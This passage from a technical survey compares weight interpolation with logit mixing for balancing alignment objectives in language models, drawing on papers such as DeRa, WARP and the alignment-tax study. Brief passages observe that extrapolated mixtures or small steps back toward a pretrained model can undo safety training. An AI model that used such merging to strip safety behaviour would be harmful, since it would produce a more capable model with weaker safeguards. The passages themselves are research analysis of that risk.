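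The formula for the difference between averaged logits and an interpolated model's logits suggests why. It contains the factor λ(1 − λ), so the estimated error is 8 times the midpoint (λ = 0.5) error at λ = 2 and 24 times at λ = 3. The formula is unreliable so far from the endpoints, but the steep growth is consistent with the collapse. It is also consistent with the results of Zheng and colleagues, whose code models still worked at λ = 1.5, where the estimated error is only 3 times the midpoint error.

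Coherent output at negative weights is a safety problem because anyone who can run both endpoints can produce a harmful mixture without training a harmful model.

Output mixing also works for models whose weights can't be averaged. The same paper mixed two chat models with 13 billion parameters and a coding model with 7 billion. With a mixing weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a programming test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With nearly equal mixing weights, it scored 22.0, less than any of the three models. A mixture can therefore do worse than every model in it without any averaging of model weights, so a drop in a benchmark score doesn't by itself prove that a barrier exists in weight space.

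### Later comparisons are close to a tie

Rame and colleagues had already tried both methods on their captioning models for BLEU1 and ROUGE. Averaging the two models' predictions worked better than averaging their weights. They considered the comparison unfair because running two models doubles the computation, and concluded that weight interpolation succeeds because it approximates averaging the predictions.

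Two later papers repeated the comparison with LLaMA-2-7B and PPO. Xie and colleagues report hypervolumes, and Kong and colleagues report average μ-weighted scores on a 0-to-1 scale. The figures are comparable only within a row.

| Trade-off | Interpolation | Output mixing | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness (Xie and colleagues) | 6.053 | 6.220 | 5.841 |
| Helpfulness and humor (Xie and colleagues) | 8.538 | 8.224 | 8.386 |
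| Faithfulness and quality of summaries (Xie and colleagues) | 2.048 | 2.020 | 2.032 |
| Helpfulness and safety (Kong and colleagues) | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.709 |
| Three summary objectives (Kong and colleagues) | 0.665 | 0.670 | 0.659 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness and humor (Kong and colleagues) | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.746 |

Weight interpolation and output mixing score within 4 percent of each other in every row, and each does better in three. The clear advantage that output mixing had in the first tests on assistant dialogue therefore did not reappear, even though the later papers used the same reward models for that task. The ranking may depend on the endpoint models, which differ between training runs.

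Some of the differences are probably noise. When a user cares about only one objective, both methods use a single unmixed endpoint, yet the scores Kong and colleagues report for the two methods differ by up to 0.004, which is about as large as the biggest difference between the methods' averages.

The differences are larger at individual settings than on average. For helpfulness and safety, output mixing leads by about 0.04 when the weight on helpfulness is 0.3 or 0.4, but interpolation leads by 0.05 at equal weights. The output mixture scores 0.463 there, less than either endpoint would score with the same weights. Kong and colleagues ran output mixing only once, so these reversals could be due to chance.

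Kong and colleagues published their results in August 2026 but used a model from 2023. Current models go through longer and more varied training, which could move endpoints further apart and make averaging their weights less accurate.

### Decoding-time realignment

Output mixing can also adjust how strongly alignment training affects a model. Liu and colleagues' decoding-time realignment (DeRa) takes a weighted average of the logits of an aligned model and its starting model. Giving the aligned model a share λ approximates training with a KL strength of β/λ, where β is the strength originally used, so a developer can try many strengths without retraining.

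Liu and colleagues checked this against models they had retrained. In a simple test, they rewarded a small summarization model only for answers between 40 and 50 tokens long. The mixtures earned about the same reward as the retrained models and wrote summaries of similar length. In a more realistic test, they trained a larger model with β = 0.1 on human judgments of Reddit summaries, then tried shares from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to KL strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. Google's PaLM 2 model judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures and the retrained models performed similarly, and in both cases a KL strength below 0.1 gave better summaries.

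The match was worse by another measure, the share of human-judged pairs in which the model assigns a higher average log-probability to the preferred summary. The gap between mixtures and retrained models widened as λ rose above 1. Large values of λ can also degrade the text. One model's task was to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding new ones. In a published example, it added content that was not in the list at λ = 0.011 and kept to the list at λ = 2. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

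In the Zephyr-7B comparison mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and used GPT-4 to grade the answers to MT-Bench's 160 questions. Averaging logits did somewhat better than averaging weights.

The logit mixture at λ = 0.5 scored almost as well as the fully aligned model, so the researchers retrained Zephyr with twice the KL strength. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 12.7 to 30.0 percent. A developer can therefore use output mixing to find a good setting, then train a single model with it. That model takes no more compute to run than the original.

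*DeRaDiff* (2026) adapts DeRa to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, and derives a version for several rewards. According to *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026), this derivation drops terms and so introduces errors that are hard to quantify. The second paper instead defines the training objective separately for each step, which makes mixing exact, but only if the endpoints are optimal for the step-level objective.

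### Merging the models that guide decoding

In *Merge and Guide*, Xie and colleagues use both approaches in sequence. They first build a merged model with Bone Soup, then adjust its next-token probabilities using a value model, which estimates how much reward the finished answer will earn after each possible next token. At each step they choose the token that maximizes

π(token) · exp(γ · V(token))

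Here π is the merged model's probability, V is the estimated value and γ is the guidance strength. An explicit value model learns to predict the reward and takes about 22 GPU-hours to train. An implicit value model needs no further training because it uses the log of the ratio of the token's probability under a preference-trained model to its probability under the starting model.

Another comparison comes from Xie and colleagues, who used a separate value model for each objective and combined the models by averaging either their outputs or their weights. The table shows the hypervolumes with plain averaging.

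| Trade-off | No guidance | Explicit, outputs averaged | Explicit, weights averaged | Implicit, outputs averaged | Implicit, weights averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 6.873 | 7.175 | 7.036 | 7.118 | 7.022 |
| Helpfulness and humor | 9.457 | 10.952 | 10.088 | 9.647 | 9.614 |
| Faithfulness and quality of summaries | 2.563 | 2.582 | 2.501 | 2.636 | 2.676 |

Averaging outputs did better in five of the six comparisons. The loss from averaging weights was usually small, but it reached 7.9 percent for the explicit models on helpfulness and humor. When Xie and colleagues merged the implicit models by Bone Soup's rule, the merged weights beat the averaged outputs on all three trade-offs, partly because that merging rule is better.

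Xie and colleagues also argue that merged value models give users more reliable control. The merged models never scored lower on controllability than averaged outputs did, but the differences amount to one or two of 55 pairs of settings.

Guidance could not replace the merged base model. On the summary task, steering one fixed model at different strengths produced only a small cluster of results, while changing the base model according to the user's preference produced a wide front.

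### What each method costs to run

Both methods use the same endpoints, so they require the same amount of training. The table compares the resources needed to run three endpoints based on LLaMA-2-7B. The base model takes 14 GB in a 16-bit format, and each LoRA adapter in the setup of Kong and colleagues adds 0.19 GB.

| | Interpolation | Output mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Memory with three fully fine-tuned models | 14 GB | 42 GB |
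| Memory with three LoRA adapters | 14 GB | 14.6 GB |
| Model runs per token | 1 | 3 |
| What the endpoints must share | architecture and starting model | vocabulary |
| To change the preference | build another merged model | change the coefficients |

The memory figures do not include the attention cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. When mixing outputs, each endpoint needs its own cache, even if the endpoints are adapters for one base model. For LLaMA-2-7B, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, so a 4,096-token conversation needs about 2 GB of cache with interpolation and 6 GB when mixing three endpoints. Running the endpoints on separate processors can shorten the wait for each token, but the total computation is still three times as large.

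Output mixing has an advantage when many users want different compromises at the same time. If the endpoints are fully fine-tuned, each setting of λ requires its own 14 GB merged model, so serving eleven settings at once would take 154 GB. Output mixing could serve all eleven from the three endpoints, which take 42 GB in total, and could change the mixing weights partway through an answer.

LoRA largely removes this advantage. A server can keep the adapters separate and add their weighted contributions inside each layer instead of building a merged model. The result is exactly the same as averaging the products BᵢAᵢ, because matrix multiplication distributes over addition. Each adapter in Kong and colleagues' setup is about 1.4 percent of the size of the base model, so three of them add only about 4 percent to the matrix calculations. Each request can then have its own λ with only one model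 run per token.

### When a gap points to nonlinearity and when the endpoints are at fault

The two methods are identical when logits are linear in the weights. So if a difference in their scores persists over many prompts, the logits aren't linear between the endpoints, provided everything else is the same and LoRA's B and A matrices weren't averaged separately. The sign-flip experiment on T5-Large is the clearest case because the flip could affect only weight averaging.

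Nonlinearity doesn't always hurt. Interpolation beat output mixing for users who cared mostly about helpfulness in the first assistant test, and for helpfulness and humor in Xie and colleagues' results. Equal average scores don't prove linearity, since two models can give quite different answers that earn the same average reward. A stricter test would compare the probabilities that both methods assign to the same fixed texts.

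When weight interpolation and output mixing fall equally far short of direct training, nonlinearity is unlikely to be the main cause. More likely causes are problems both methods share: poorly trained endpoints, errors in the endpoints' probabilities for compromise answers, and the limits of mixing one token at a time.

In such cases, output mixing brings little benefit for its extra compute, and better endpoints may help more. Bone Soup, which trains the endpoints on mixed rewards, had a larger hypervolume than both weight interpolation and output mixing on all three of Xie and colleagues' trade-offs. Its lead over the better of the two was about 3 to 18 times the difference between those two, although its extra step away from the starting model may explain part of the lead.

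Even when both methods fall short, the same endpoints may still support better results. Evolutionary Soups, a method developed by Kong and colleagues, keeps the endpoints fixed and mixes their intermediate results inside the network. The mixing weights vary with the layer and the text, and an evolutionary search finds good rules for setting them. The method averaged 0.776 for helpfulness and safety, 0.730 for summaries and 0.732 for the three assistant objectives, higher than both simpler methods on every task. Part of the gain comes from calibration, because the method picks the best of up to 40 candidates for each user, while the simpler methods used λ = μ. The search took 350 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as training the endpoints. Direct training still scored higher on the assistant task alone, which Kong and colleagues attribute to the limits of the endpoints.

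## Interpolating back toward the starting model: experiments and developers' reports

Developers can also interpolate with only one trained model, by averaging it with its own starting model:

θ(λ) = θ₀ + λδ

λ is the aligned model's share in the interpolation. The trade-off is between what alignment training improves, usually a reward, and what it can damage, such as general abilities, calibration, or closeness to the starting model, measured by KL divergence.

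### Why one delta should be easier to scale than two are to merge

Interpolating back toward the starting model involves only one delta, so there are no sign conflicts. The two models also share their neuron order, and the training checkpoints form a path of working models between them, though not a straight one. They are usually closer together than two models fine-tuned from the same start. If curvature is the same in every direction and two models have deltas of equal length at right angles, interpolating between them produces twice the error of interpolating from either one back to the start.

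KL regularization gives another reason for optimism. If training found the exact optimum for its reward, mixing the aligned and starting models' outputs gives the optimum for a KL strength of β/λ, as in decoding-time realignment. As λ grows, the average reward rises at a rate of V/β, where V is the variance in reward among the mixture's answers to the same prompt. The KL divergence rises at a rate of λV/β². Dividing the first rate by the second gives

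reward gained per unit of KL = β/λ

Reward therefore rises ten times as much per unit of KL divergence at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1. If V stays constant, the midpoint has half the reward gain and a quarter of the KL divergence of λ = 1. The same is true of interpolated weights to the extent that logits are linear in the weights.

The formula doesn't cover general abilities. Nobody trained the starting model to maximize a particular benchmark score, so the score need not peak there. It could rise and then fall along the line between the two models, in which case a model in the middle would score higher than both endpoints.

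The expectation is also weaker when the starting model is the pretrained model rather than the chat model just before preference training. Several training stages then separate the endpoints, their weights are likely to differ more, and they may need different prompt formats.

### The alignment tax of RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this line in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the "alignment tax" is the loss of earlier abilities that it causes. The researchers taught the language model OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then trained it on a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Their main method sampled several answers to each prompt, fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest reward, and repeated the process with the updated model.

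As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first, then declined. Averaging the final weights with the starting weights recovered some of these abilities but lowered the reward.

The resulting trade-off curve was better than those of nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping training early, penalizing changes to the weights, LoRA, and training the model to imitate the starting model's outputs. Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared averaging with KL penalties under PPO. Early stopping and KL penalties are the natural ways to train directly for this trade-off, so interpolation did better here than the direct training it is usually compared with.

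They also tried mixing pretraining data into RLHF. Even with up to four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data, this did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. The added data covered only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining set.

### Different coefficients by layer

Lin and colleagues then divided the network's 26 layers into three parts and averaged one part at a time, leaving the other two fully aligned. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the older abilities. The same happened with models trained by DPO and PPO.

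Their explanation is that early layers compute features that many tasks share, such as representations of words. They support it with a simplified classifier in which two models each rely on n features, n_o of them in common, and each feature fails with probability p. Averaging helps similar tasks more than unrelated ones by

F(√2(1 − p)n / √(n + n_o)) − F((1 − p)√n)

where F is a cumulative distribution function. The difference is zero if both models use the same features. If they share none, the first argument is √2 times the second. The classifier has a single feature layer, so applying the result to a transformer's early layers is an analogy.

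They gave each of the three parts its own coefficient to exploit the differences between layers. They fixed the average of the coefficients and chose the combination with the highest reward. For several training methods, this gave a better trade-off curve than a single coefficient. Using six or nine parts still beat a single coefficient but did slightly worse than three, because the search raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension.

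The method also worked on Zephyr-7B-β. Its win rate against GPT-4's answers, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.10 to 9.32 percent, its reading score from 37.47 to 38.93, and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. This test compared the merged model only with the original, so it doesn't show how much the separate coefficients contributed.

They recommend an averaging ratio of 0.2 for general use. In their formula, this is the aligned model's share, so the merged model would be 80% starting model. They also say this ratio doesn't hurt alignment, which would be less surprising if 0.2 were the starting model's share. Both readings are worth testing before adopting the recommendation.

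### Reward at equal KL in WARP

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) measured a model's reward at a given KL divergence from its starting model. They trained copies of Google's Gemma 7B by RL on conversation prompts, changing only the order of the prompts between runs. They then merged two copies and interpolated between the merged model and the starting model at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

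The baseline was the ordinary training runs, evaluated every 100 steps, which amounts to testing early stopping at many points. The interpolated models consistently had higher reward at the same KL. Training longer before interpolating helped even at low KL, so training further and then interpolating back worked better than stopping early.

Part of this lead may come from the merged endpoint, which combined two training runs using SLERP (spherical linear interpolation). SLERP follows an arc instead of a straight line, so it preserves the length of the deltas. The deltas were nearly at right angles, even though the runs had the same reward. A plain average of two such deltas is only about 71 percent as long as each of them, so plain averaging already moves the model back toward the start.

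If the deltas are equally long and the angle between them is the same in every layer, SLERP at the midpoint restores the length lost in averaging the deltas without changing the average's direction. The SLERP model and the plain-average model then lie on the same line through the starting model, and scaling the average delta up by 1.4 gives the SLERP model. In practice, the two methods performed similarly at low KL, but SLERP did better at high KL.

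As λ increased, the reward rose quickly and then flattened, while the KL divergence rose in almost a straight line. If the variance V is constant, the formulas above predict a straight line for the reward and a curve for the KL. The measured shapes make more sense if V shrinks as the model concentrates on good answers, though WARP's training method doesn't aim for exactly the optimum that the formulas assume.

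Ramé and colleagues also prove that the interpolated front lies above the straight line between its ends. The proof assumes that the reward has no barrier and that interpolating weights is equivalent to averaging the two models' probabilities. But averaging probabilities is the same as choosing between the models at random, so the proof doesn't show that interpolation beats a random choice. The comparison with the training runs is better evidence.

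WARP then starts another round of training and merging from the model at λ = 0.3, and repeats this for five rounds. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral, a larger open-weight model, a single RL run scored 0.07 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. WARP scored 0.13 after one round, 0.18 after three and 0.17 after five. These scores suggest that the higher rewards reflect some real improvement. The rewards alone are weaker evidence, because the reward model becomes less reliable far from the starting model.

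### Calibration and accuracy between pretrained and instruction-tuned models

More recently, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) ran sweeps along the longer line from a pretrained model to its released chat version. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, they measured accuracy and expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. A model that is 90 percent confident but right only 40 percent of the time has an error of 0.5.

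The table gives results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Each cell lists results for the pretrained model, the midpoint and the instruction-tuned model, in that order. The Llama midpoint uses SLERP and the others use linear interpolation, but the two methods gave nearly identical results on this test.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 → 30.4 → 29.8 | 0.02 → 0.27 → 0.64 |
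| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 → 44.0 → 39.8 | 0.02 → 0.27 → 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 → 51.6 → 47.8 | 0.04 → 0.22 → 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 → 29.0 → 28.1 | 0.06 → 0.11 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 → 36.4 → 32.8 | 0.04 → 0.12 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 → 45.5 → 43.1 | 0.06 → 0.15 → 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 → 36.5 → 37.7 | 0.06 → 0.05 → 0.19 |

The midpoint was more accurate than both endpoints for six of the seven models, although the lead was tiny for the smallest Qwen model. It was always better calibrated than the instruction-tuned model. Hu and colleagues conclude that merging helps more as models get larger. The Gemma results fit this conclusion, but among the Qwen models the middle size gained most.

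For Gemma-3-12B, accuracy follows a parabola closely. The one through the two ends and the midpoint is

accuracy = 42.35 + 9.29λ − 11.82λ²

It predicts the other eight interpolated scores to within 0.25 points and peaks at λ = 0.39. On this test, instruction tuning seems to have moved the weights in a useful direction but about two and a half times as far as it should have.

The same parabola fits much of the decline in scores beyond λ = 1, where Hu and colleagues describe a "performance cliff". It predicts scores of 36.5 at λ = 1.2 and 29.7 at λ = 1.5, and the measured scores were 36.7 and 29.5. At λ = 2, the model scored 11.6, somewhat below the predicted 13.7. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell much more sharply, from 55.8 percent at λ = 1 to 0.6 percent at λ = 2.

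Other abilities show an ordinary trade-off. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions such as a minimum length, Gemma-3-12B scored 19.4 when pretrained, 46.4 at the midpoint and 77.1 after instruction tuning. On hard mathematics problems, it scored 16.3, 43.3 and 55.8. The paper suggests λ = 0.5 as a simple default, but that would lower this model's IFEval score by 31 points.

Interpolation also improved predictions of how groups of people answer survey questions and similar tasks. The best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the pretrained model and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned one. A well-calibrated model may do better because the task is to predict a range of answers rather than pick one.

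All these comparisons are between interpolated models and the two endpoints. Hu and colleagues did not train models directly for both accuracy and calibration, so better training might improve on every interpolated model. *EpiCaR* (2026) proposes a training method for calibration and uses this kind of interpolation as a baseline.

### Large losses in the last tenth of the line

Some scores changed abruptly between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The table shows how much of the gain from instruction tuning remained at λ = 0.9, where the pretrained model had a share of only 10 percent. ToxiGen is a toxicity test on which higher scores are safer.

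| Test and model | Pretrained | λ = 0.9 | Instruction-tuned | Gain kept at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, Gemma-3-12B | 43.2 | 58.2 | 86.4 | 35% |
| ToxiGen, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.3 | 58.1 | 82.8 | none |
| IFEval, Gemma-3-12B | 19.4 | 76.2 | 77.1 | 98% |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 56.8 | 71.4 | 65% |
| IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 39.2 | 73.0 | 48% |

Either a threshold effect or differences in testing could explain the jumps. The paper doesn't say whether every model received prompts in the same chat format. If only the instruction-tuned models received chat-formatted prompts, that difference alone could produce a jump.

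Some of the IFEval scores look unreliable. At λ = 0.6, the linear merge of Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.7 and the SLERP merge scored 53.4, although their MMLU-Pro scores differed by only 0.1 points. Models that similar should not differ so much in following simple instructions.

The ToxiGen results matter most for alignment because they suggest that a small step toward the pretrained model can undo most of the safety training. Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. But all nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen.

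A merge could also be more dangerous than the pretrained model without scoring worse on toxicity, because a model that follows instructions better without being any safer is more useful to someone with harmful aims. Gemma-3-12B's midpoint merge scored almost the same as the pretrained model on ToxiGen but more than twice as high on IFEval.

### Developers' accounts of merging back

The weights of at least one released model were moved slightly back toward an earlier checkpoint. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or reason first. Its developers extended the model's context length, trained it on reasoning and demonstration answers, and then used a variant of DPO called anchored preference optimization. After this training, the model did worse than before on RULER, a long-context test.

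Hugging Face traced the loss to the reasoning training and noted that the preference data contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens. The developers averaged the checkpoints from preference training, then merged the result with an earlier checkpoint that was good at long contexts, using weights of 0.9 for the average and 0.1 for the earlier checkpoint. The merged model matched the base model's RULER score on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

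This recovery is larger than the simple theories predict. If the score changed linearly, a 10 percent share of the earlier checkpoint would recover 10 percent of the loss. If the score fell quadratically from a peak at that checkpoint, the same share would recover 19 percent. The ability may have returned abruptly once the share passed a threshold, or averaging the preference-trained checkpoints may have already recovered part of it. Hugging Face reports that weights of 0.9 and 0.1 performed best but doesn't publish a curve of scores at other ratios, which could help distinguish these explanations.

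Developers often change several things at once, which makes the effect of merging hard to isolate. Arcee AI's *Extending AFM-4.5B to 64k Context Length* describes using merging, distillation (training a model to imitate another) and averages of several models to extend a model's context from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The evaluations come from an early checkpoint, which the company continued to train.

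Published accounts also favor successes. In Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, the SmolLM3 team acknowledges that polished reports "only show what worked". Developers can easily discard a failed merge because making one takes very little compute, so released models are weak evidence of how often merging fails.

They also don't show whether merging was better than fixing the training. For SmolLM3, the obvious alternative was to add longer examples to the reasoning and preference data, but Hugging Face doesn't report comparing the merged model with one trained that way.
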